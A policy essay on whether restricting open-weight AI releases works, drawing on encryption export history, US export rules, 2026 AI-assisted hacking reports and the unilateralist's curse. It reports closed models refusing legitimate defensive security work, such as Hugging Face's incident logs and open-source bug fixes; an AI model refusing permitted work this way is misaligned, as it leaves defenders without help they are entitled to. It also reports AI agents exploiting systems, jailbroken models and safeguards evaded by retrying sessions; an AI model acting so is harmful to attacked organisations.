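Willison describes hobbyists who ran the smaller Kimi K2.5 on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory by loading parts of the model from disk as needed. The model wrote about 1.7 tokens a second. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens for each attempt on its simulated company network. Even if the model wrote only a tenth of those tokens and read the rest, the writing alone would take the laptop 68 days, so an attacker with such a machine would do better to rent computing power.

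Seven companies were offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter on the day Moonshot published its weights. A government could require hosts like these to verify their customers and watch for signs of an attack, as developers of closed models do. The International Center for Law & Economics, which opposes controls on chips and models, favours governing the places where people use and abuse AI, such as cloud services and identity systems.

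An attacker could respond by renting bare chips and installing the weights himself, so that the chips' owner would see little of what the model was doing. He could also use a host in a country without the rule. Both take more skill or effort than opening an account with an ordinary host, so the rule would probably deter some attackers and inconvenience the others. Legitimate customers would also lose some privacy, which is one reason they choose open weights.

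### Encryption in the 1990s

Opponents of restrictions most often cite the precedent of the US government's attempt to control exports of encryption software. According to ISACA's *When intelligence becomes a controlled capability*, US law classified strong encryption as a munition. For much of the 1990s, companies that wanted to avoid the licensing rules sold software with weaker encryption abroad. Netscape's international browser used 40-bit keys, while the American version used 128-bit keys.

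A key of *n* bits has 2<sup>*n*</sup> possible values, so trying every 128-bit key takes 2<sup>88</sup> times as long as trying every 40-bit key. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez broke a message encrypted with a 40-bit key in eight days, using about 120 workstations.

Foreigners who wanted strong encryption could get it anyway. Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a program for encrypting email, in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. The US government investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case. Its export rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters published the source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into a computer. After court rulings and pressure from industry, the government lifted most of the controls in January 2000. Some of the damage lasted until at least 2015, when researchers found that many websites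 still accepted the weak export keys and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

This history fits the futility argument in several ways. The software crossed borders as easily as any other file, criminals could use PGP, and ordinary customers got worse security. But most foreign users of Netscape presumably never looked for a stronger product, so the controls did affect what people used for several years, mainly among people there was no need to restrict.

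The comparison with encryption fails when the product is expensive to make. A skilled programmer could write strong encryption from published mathematics, but pre-training a model like Kimi K3 costs tens of millions of dollars. Nobody could smuggle the model out as a book either, because its 2.8 trillion weights would fill 2.8 billion pages at 1,000 numbers per page. A restriction on weights that nobody has yet published or stolen is therefore much harder to evade than the encryption controls were.

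Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, and online banking and shopping came to depend on it. A model that finds security flaws can help both the owner of a system and someone trying to break in, so the benefits of spreading encryption are only weak evidence about the effects of spreading such a model.

Courts may also treat weights differently from encryption code. Daniel Bernstein, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the encryption rules because they prevented him from sharing an algorithm called Snuffle. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed that the constitutional protection of free speech could cover source code. An article in Lawfare argues that this reasoning should not extend to weights, because programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, whereas weights only give instructions to a machine. If courts accept that distinction,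 an argument that helped defeat the encryption controls will not protect publishers of weights.

### The American control on closed weights

The US government first tried to control exports of weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The new rule covered closed models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more operations. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Implementing Its Framework* (2025) explains that this total included operations used for fine-tuning but not those used to collect and prepare data.

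A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad, and officials would normally refuse one. An exception covered most recipients in the United States and 18 allied countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The government also set security standards for storing the weights abroad, to make theft harder.

The rule exempted open-weight models, and the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) promised that it would not "in any way inhibit" their publication. *The open-weight paradox* criticises the controls for reaching only a narrow class of models. A company that could not get permission to send its weights to one Chinese customer could legally have given them to everyone in China by publishing them. In practice, few companies would give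 away their best model to avoid applying for a licence.

The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one. Officials thus accepted the futility argument for capabilities that anyone could already download, but rejected it for those that only closed developers had. This distinction is sensible, although the rule would have covered fewer and fewer models unless closed models kept their lead.

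Very few models would have qualified at first, since by Epoch AI's count the first notable model above the threshold appeared a month after the rule.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule's licensing requirements. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The rule therefore provides no evidence about whether such restrictions work.

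The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 took effect and came closer to what critics fear. Corgea says they cut off even Anthropic employees who were not US citizens, and that the government lifted the controls after three weeks. Corgea adds that critics thought the controls mainly gave Chinese developers extra time to catch up.

### Which models attackers use

A duty not to publish weights could affect attackers if they mostly use open weights, but if they mostly use closed services, how well the developers of those services police their customers matters more. Evidence from 2026 points to both kinds of use.

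In July, Aaron Walton of the security firm Expel said that criminals were still more likely to use Claude and ChatGPT than open-weight models, which took considerable skill and computing power to use. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reported his assessment and added that underground markets sold jailbroken versions of leading models. Walton spoke before the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 were released.

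In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published in November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The NCSC attributed the rise to attackers combining automated hacking frameworks with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (quoted in Johnson, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, 2026). The frameworks direct a model through an attack, though their developers originally intended them for security testing. The resellers sell access to models that run on somebody else's service. A ban on publishing weights would not affect these resellers, but closed developers can look for their accounts and shut them down.

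The best known of these frameworks is Artex. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) says that Artex was reportedly behind an October attack on the European Commission, and that the FBI has warned of its use by criminals and state-backed groups. Such frameworks supply some of the skill that Walton said open-weight models required, so his assessment may already be out of date.

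Attackers don't always need the newest models either. Johnson writes that skilled attackers with a sophisticated framework can turn even easily available models, such as DeepSeek's, into powerful hacking tools. Eric Loui of the security firm CrowdStrike told a conference in November that the safeguards on these older models were easy to overcome, and that attackers could open a new session and try again if necessary. In one case, an attacker chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in. Ninety minutes later the agent had found and exploited a flaw that exposed the organisation's database to unauthorised commands.

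According to the NCSC, the attackers it observed exploited no new kinds of weakness, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. Withholding the next frontier model would do little to stop attacks like these, because attackers already have models that are good enough. This is good evidence for the futility argument when attackers use existing weights to exploit old weaknesses, but much weaker evidence about a future model that can break into well-defended systems.

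People have also misused closed services in many documented cases. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Claude to automate much of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. ICAEW's *November cyber roundup* notes that critics wanted more detail to confirm the account, and that Claude had invented usernames and passwords and presented public information as secret. Anthropic's terms did not stop the group, but the company could ban its accounts and warn the targets, which a developer that had published the weights could not have done.

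Such reports probably make closed models look more popular with attackers than they are. Anthropic can find misuse of Claude because the requests pass through its servers, but nobody similarly records what people do with open weights on their own machines.

### Determined and opportunistic attackers

How much a restriction achieves also depends on how hard attackers are willing to work. In 2024, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* predicted that the more sophisticated uses of AI would remain with groups that had expertise, resources and good training data, and that AI would make simpler attacks easier for novices. An intelligence agency can install any public model on its own computers and may be able to steal a closed one, but a novice who has to find the weights, rent chips and configure a framework may give up.

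The JadePuffer attack in the summer of 2026 shows what such a person might attempt. A single hacker used AI agents to write exploit code, steal data and negotiate a ransom. One agent rewrote its exploit in 31 seconds. Sysdig, the security company that uncovered the attack, thought somebody with no experience of ransomware might be able to do the same. But Walton pointed out that the AI may have invented the bitcoin address for the payment. It had also encrypted the victim's data in a way that did not allow recovery. A more experienced criminal would probably have caught both mistakes.

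Suppose opportunistic attackers cause 40% of the harm, and the extra difficulty created by a restriction deters half of them. Even if every determined attacker evades the restriction, it still prevents 20% of the harm. These numbers are only illustrative, and the fraction deterred probably falls as frameworks and resellers become easier to use.

Axios' reporting suggests that in mid-2026 criminals still chose closed services over open weights, even though those services could monitor and ban them, apparently because they were easier to use. Hosted access removes much of the difficulty of using open weights, so rules on hosts matter more than they might seem to.

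Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* warns companies that attackers they once dismissed as low-risk may now be much more dangerous. If so, deterring novices matters more than it used to.

### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

In the best-known case of a restriction hurting a defender, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's investigators as they examined the July 2026 attack on the company, so they turned to the open-weight GLM-5.2. According to The Batch's *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, the investigators had first tried Claude Opus and Fable, but the logs they submitted were full of real attack commands, which triggered the safeguards.

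Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that analysing the logs with AI took hours instead of the usual days. Running GLM-5.2 on its own hardware also let the company do this without sending the attacker's data, or the stolen passwords and keys in the logs, outside the company. A closed model would not have allowed this, even with no safeguards.

Hugging Face called this "the asymmetry problem" because no usage policy bound its attacker. It did not yet know which model the attacker had used. The attack turned out to come from OpenAI's own agents, so the asymmetry in this case was between a closed developer and everybody else. Hugging Face also wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other companies to choose and test a model they could run themselves before they needed it.

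Other defenders have had similar trouble. The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack* describes a team that asked Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex to review the security of its own open-source project. One tool stopped early, and the other proposed switching to a less capable model. Sacks said that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. A few cases cannot show how often this happens, but they do show that the restrictions burden legitimate users.

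### Vetted access for defenders

A log of attack commands looks the same whether an investigator or an attacker submits it, so a safeguard that checks only the request will sometimes block investigators. Developers can reduce this problem by verifying users' identities. SC Media mentions two such schemes, OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which give approved defenders access to models with stronger hacking skills. Because the models stay on the developer's servers, the developer can cut off a user who abuses them, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked.

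These schemes help only people who join before an emergency. The intruders moved through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, which would have left little time to apply. Approval is probably also easier for a large software company than for a volunteer or a small hospital abroad. Some skilled users avoid the new models. A researcher at Suzu Labs told SC Media that he still used Claude Opus 4.6 for security work because the safeguards on its successors increasingly blocked legitimate analysis.

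Defenders face constraints besides access to models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports a September warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers could, and that automated defences would struggle to keep pace. Publishing more weights would give defenders more models to choose from, but they would still have to be careful about letting one make changes to a working hospital network.

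Vetted access to a hosted model cannot fully replace open weights for defenders who need privacy. But Hugging Face only needed a fairly capable model to read its logs, provided that the model would not refuse and that the company could run it itself. A ban on publishing the weights of models with exceptional hacking skills would probably have left GLM-5.2 available, since it scored well below the best closed models on hacking tests.

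## Whether open releases cause the spread they call inevitable

Hugging Face could turn to GLM-5.2 because Z.ai had chosen to publish it. The spread that defenders of open release call inevitable consists largely of such choices. Critics could therefore argue that the futility argument is self-fulfilling, because companies that publish a model in the belief that everyone will soon have the capability anyway are causing the spread they predict.

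Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* makes a typical version of the argument that the spread is inevitable, pointing out that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and Moonshot are mostly outside Washington's reach and that Hugging Face already holds two million open models. Both facts result from earlier decisions. Nobody can withdraw the two million models, but each of the four companies still decides whether to publish its next model.

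An open release makes later releases more likely only if it gives other developers weights to build on, teaches them something, or puts them under pressure to publish too. A release that only adds one model to those already public does not support the charge that open releases cause further spread.

### Models built on Llama

ChatBIT, the Chinese military project built on Llama, is the best-known case of reuse. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) describes a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the army's Academy of Military Science. The researchers fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter Llama model to process intelligence and answer questions for commanders. They reported that ChatBIT beat models roughly 90% as capable as GPT-4, but did not explain how they measured this. They used only 100,000 military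 dialogue records, which Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called "a drop in the ocean". Two researchers at a state aircraft maker also used Llama 2 to train strategies for jamming enemy electronics.

The project doesn't show that China's military gained anything it could not have had otherwise. Alibaba had published its own model of similar size, Qwen-14B, nine months earlier. *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives Qwen-14B a score of 66.3 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 55.0 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

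It is also unclear which release the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta announced the original LLaMA. RSIS's *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025) also names Llama 2. If the researchers used the original, they may have had the leaked copy, in which case ChatBIT would be evidence about leaks rather than open release.

### Methods that rivals adopted

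Alibaba itself had learned from Meta. Bai and colleagues wrote that they adopted LLaMA's approach to training, and they listed their changes to its design. Starting from a tested design saved them some experiments, but they trained their own weights on up to 3 trillion tokens instead of using Meta's. The *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) also credits the Llama models with increasing interest in open models.

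When Meta's Llama was the best open-weight model, Lambert recalls, researchers in both the United States and China ran their experiments on it, and the results influenced later models. Alibaba's Qwen is now the default. Developers also combine ideas from several publishers. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a Korean model that uses a component DeepSeek published to select which earlier parts of a text are relevant. Each new word fragment then draws on only 2,048 positions, or 1.6% of a long document, which greatly reduces computation. The model combines this with gated attention, another published technique.

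This is good evidence that publication speeds up other developers, but withholding weights would only partly prevent this speedup, because a company can keep its weights private and still describe its method in a paper. Much of LLaMA's design also came from earlier papers by other groups, so Alibaba could probably have assembled something similar without Meta, though with more trial and error.

### Pressure to publish

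Competition can also push a company to publish. Baidu had kept its models closed, but Meinhardt and colleagues note that it has since released the weights of some flagship models. In the United States, the venture capital firm a16z uses the success of Chinese open models to argue for more American ones. Its *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI* says 80% of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones, and Alibaba's Qwen models have passed 700 million downloads. As an investor, a16z has an interest in the conclusion, but governments and companies make the same argument.

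ChatBIT created pressure both to restrict open models and to widen access to them. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the news showed the need for the ENFORCE Act, which, according to Just Security, could effectively stop American developers from releasing open-weight models. That same month, November 2024, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama, as RSIS notes.

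Restrictions, like releases, can encourage rivals to publish. The R Street Institute describes how the founder of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, took advantage of American limits by publicly lamenting the "sudden restriction of certain frontier models". If companies respond to releases by publishing and to restrictions by advertising their own openness, it is very hard to tell how many releases any one decision caused.

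*How far behind are open models?* found that the gap between open and closed models grew after DeepSeek R1 came out. This is weak evidence against the charge that open releases cause further spread, because if each release made the next one come sooner, one might expect open models to keep gaining on closed ones. But closed developers could read DeepSeek's paper too, so R1 might have sped up everyone without narrowing the gap.

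### What would have come anyway

Some companies that publish model weights today were already building models before the releases that supposedly prompted them to start. GLM-130B, from the laboratory behind Z.ai, came out before LLaMA. Meinhardt and colleagues write that Alibaba's Qwen models were in development long before DeepSeek became famous.

Withholding any one open model would usually have delayed public access to its capabilities by months. By Cloutier and colleagues' measure, open models first matched GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, when Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. DeepSeek V3 scored higher in December, so without Llama 3.1 the public would have waited at most five more months, provided that DeepSeek did not depend on it. Without Kimi K3, open models would have lagged by almost eight months instead of 4.4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index in mid-July 2026.

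Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to calculate such waits. Suppose that each route to a capability, such as a leak or a rival's release, delivers it at random at an average rate of *λ*<sub>j</sub> times a year. If the routes are independent, the rates add up, and the expected wait is

1 / (*λ*<sub>1</sub> + *λ*<sub>2</sub> + … + *λ*<sub>n</sub>) years.

If five developers would each publish such a model once every two years on average, together they would publish 2.5 a year, and the expected wait for one would be 4.8 months. If one developer never publishes, the wait rises to six months. If four never do, it rises to two years. Each developer that stops publishing adds more to the wait than the one before, so the first company to hold back gains the least delay by doing so.

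Commey concludes that DeepSeek's release of R1 shortened any advantage the United States could gain by withholding models on its own. But the model takes developers' release rates as given and independent, so it leaves out the influence of one developer's decision on another's, which is what the self-fulfilling charge is about. Suppose that when one of the five developers stops, the other four feel less pressure and each publish at a rate of 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. The wait then becomes 7.5 months, so one company's restraint adds 2.7 months instead of 1.2. Nobody has measured how strongly these decisions affect one another.

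### "If I don't, someone else will"

A developer might accept all this and still say that its own release makes no difference. The standard philosophical paper on this kind of excuse is Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975), which discusses cases like that of a scientist who takes a job making chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover thought the argument was very hard to dispute for anyone who judges actions mainly by their consequences, and he accepted that an action that truly changes nothing is not wrong on those grounds. But he thought people are often mistaken when they claim to make no difference.

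One reason is what Glover called a size illusion. *Making No Difference* (2021), Pomona College's course notes on the paper, explains that people can easily move from the true belief that a donation will not end a famine to the false belief that it will not help anyone. Similarly, publishing a model 90 days before a rival does hardly affects the long-run spread of AI, but it could matter a great deal to a hospital that criminals attack in those 90 days.

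Another mistake is to treat a very small harm as no harm. Glover imagined 100 bandits robbing 100 villagers who each have a plate of 100 beans for lunch. Every bandit takes one bean from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but together the bandits take all the food. Glover held each bandit responsible for an equal share of the total, which is one lunch. The same reasoning applies when ten companies each raise the best open model's ability by a few points.

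Glover also described spirals, in which a small act influences what others do. For example, a voter who abandons a losing party makes it look weaker, which drives away more voters. If releasing a model pressures other companies to publish theirs, it has the same kind of effect, and a company that counts only the direct effects of its own model will underestimate the difference its release makes.

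The effect of a release also depends on who receives the capability. In Commey's model, an actor with access rate *λ* would have had the capability after *t* years anyway with probability 1 − e<sup>−*λt*</sup>, so publishing at once raises that probability by e<sup>−*λt*</sup>. Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. At these rates, publication raises the attackers' chance of having access after one year by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. It raises the chance by nearly 100 points for opportunistic criminals, who might have almost no other route. This last figure is too high if another company is about to publish, because the criminals could then download that company's model.

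Glover's points do not cover cases where two companies publish equally dangerous models on the same day. Neither company could have prevented the harm by withholding its own model, so each can correctly say that its release made no difference.

Parfit (1984) replied to this kind of reasoning in *Reasons and Persons*, in a chapter on mistakes in moral mathematics. He imagined two people who simultaneously shoot a third, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it does no harm by itself. The companies should therefore consider the combined effect of their releases.

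Parfit's reply works only if the releases do more harm than good as a group. Shooting someone has no benefits, whereas open weights help researchers, small companies and defenders. If the releases together do more good than harm, the same reasoning counts in favour of each one. Even if they do more harm, Amazon cannot protect anybody from Moonshot's and Z.ai's models by withholding its own if those two companies are certain to publish. This is true even if all three would share responsibility for the harm. At most Amazon could set an example, and Glover thought that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less".

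### The unilateralist's curse

Even developers who care only about the common good will publish too often if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explained why. Suppose that publishing a certain model would do more harm than good, that *N* developers are able to publish one like it, and that each has a chance *p* of wrongly judging it beneficial. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

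1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>.

The most optimistic developer decides for everyone, because one release is enough. The chance that at least one developer releases by mistake is calculated in the same way as the chance of a leak among many recipients. If each developer independently has a 10% chance of error, that chance is 41% with five developers and 65% with ten, even though on average nine of the ten judge correctly.

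The table shows how the 65% changes with the developers' behaviour.

| What the ten developers do | Chance that at least one publishes |
|---|---|
| Each has a 10% chance of publishing | 65% |
| One rules out publishing | 61% |
| Five rule out publishing | 41% |
| All ten halve their chance to 5% | 40% |
| All ten rule out publishing | 0% |
| All ten double their chance to 20% | 89% |

A developer that holds back alone lowers the risk by only about four percentage points, which may seem too little to justify losing customers. Ten such reductions add up to 39 points, but all ten developers holding back together could remove the full 65, so judging each decision separately greatly understates what they could achieve together. The last row shows how believing that publication is inevitable could make it so. If each developer becomes twice as willing to publish because it expects the others to,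 publication becomes almost certain.

These figures are too high because they assume that developers' errors are independent. Developers read the same research and may run the same safety tests. If all ten relied entirely on one test, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance of publication would be 10%. The true figure is probably between 10% and 65%. But companies also publish for profit, so they may be more likely to release a harmful model than they would be through honest error alone.

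The number of developers that have a capability also depends on which capability it is. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, hardly anyone else had a model as good at writing exploits, so one company's restraint had a large effect on the spread of that capability. The effect becomes very small once a dozen companies have such a model.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Developers could share their evidence before deciding, take a vote, or leave the decision to an institution. A developer that cannot consult the others can require a larger expected benefit before it acts, because its choice changes the outcome only if the others were more pessimistic. In one of their examples, the values of possible projects average zero, with a standard deviation of 1, and everyone's estimates err by about as much. A developer should go ahead only if its estimate of a project's value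 is above 0.54 when one other developer could act, and above 1 when three others could.

Biologists have coordinated in this way. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different organisms, and the pause held until the Asilomar conference set guidelines in February 1975. An agreement among American companies would not be enough for open weights. Bostrom and colleagues point out that national laws can recreate the problem between countries, because the most permissive country then decides for all. China is considering limits of its own, and in July The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) suggested they may now be necessary.

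*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that history owes a great deal to people who acted alone, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that the past does not clearly favour conformity. They cite Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would probably have disapproved. They reply that strong pressures to obey may have held such people back too much, so the curse could have been a useful counterweight. That defence hardly applies to companies like Moonshot and Amazon, which win customers and praise for publishing.

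Bostrom and colleagues also describe someone who acted because he expected a rival to do the same. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction and resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which helped start Britain's own project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat.

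### Forecasts of nuclear spread

Nuclear weapons have spread much less than once seemed likely. In March 1963, when four countries had them, President Kennedy said that "unless we are successful" there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By the end of 1975 there were at most seven, including India, which had tested a device but had no arsenal, and Israel, which has never confirmed its weapons. There are nine today. After Kennedy's forecast, governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tightened controls on nuclear materials and offered allies protection, so the forecast may have helped to prevent the spread it described.

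The comparison with nuclear weapons supports restraint in one respect. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that both technologies need scarce physical inputs, uranium or plutonium for a bomb and advanced chips for a frontier model. But they think the differences matter more. A country can run a nuclear power station without making bomb fuel, whereas the same AI model can help design both medicines and poisons. Private companies also dominate AI, having built 51 notable models in 2023 while governments built two.

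Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make the fullest case against the comparison, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). They give three reasons:

- **AI is general.** Most of its uses have nothing to do with weapons, so controls burden far more legitimate users.
- **AI has no ingredient like enriched uranium.** Chips come closest, but smugglers move them, rivals learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the number that a developer needs.
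- **The value of AI is a matter of degree.** Even a primitive nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, while an old AI model is merely worse than a new one.

The first reason is strong and supports premise 5. The second is decisive for a model that anyone can download, but less so for one whose weights remain on a company's servers, because those weights are an ingredient that others cannot easily get until they build an equally capable model. The third applies better to competition between states than to misuse, because an old model that can break into hospitals remains dangerous as long as the hospitals have the same weaknesses.

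Horowitz and Kahn also accept that export controls can delay competitors for a time, and they say the policy question is how to use that time. Their objection is therefore a convincing argument against trying to restrict AI permanently, but it does not rule out a delay of months.

### Valuable technologies that people left unused

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) disputes the broader idea that people always build whatever is profitable. Its counterexamples include nuclear energy, geoengineering, human cloning and the genetic modification of humans. Countries have barely pursued the last two, even though they have no explicit agreement not to and might gain a competitive advantage. A scientist in China who edited the genes of babies went to prison. US regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000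 people a year worldwide.

The last example shows that restraint can do terrible harm. Grace also chose cases of restraint and did not count technologies that spread despite attempts to stop them, so her list shows that restraint is possible but not how often it succeeds. Her criticism of a common assumption is more useful here. She argues that people tend to think they cannot stall a technology at all if they cannot stall it forever, so they ask whether it can be stopped rather than how long it can be delayed.

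Most of her examples also differ from open weights because one doctor who breaks a ban on cloning does not give everyone else the ability to clone people, while a single upload makes a model's weights available to everyone. Scientific secrets are a closer match. In early 1939 Leo Szilárd asked fellow physicists not to publish their work on chain reactions. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper two German scientists had written to their country's war ministry about nuclear explosives. From 1940, American scientists and journals agreed to hold such papers back, and this largely worked. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the Americans had stopped publishing on fission, guessed the reason, and urged Stalin to build a bomb.
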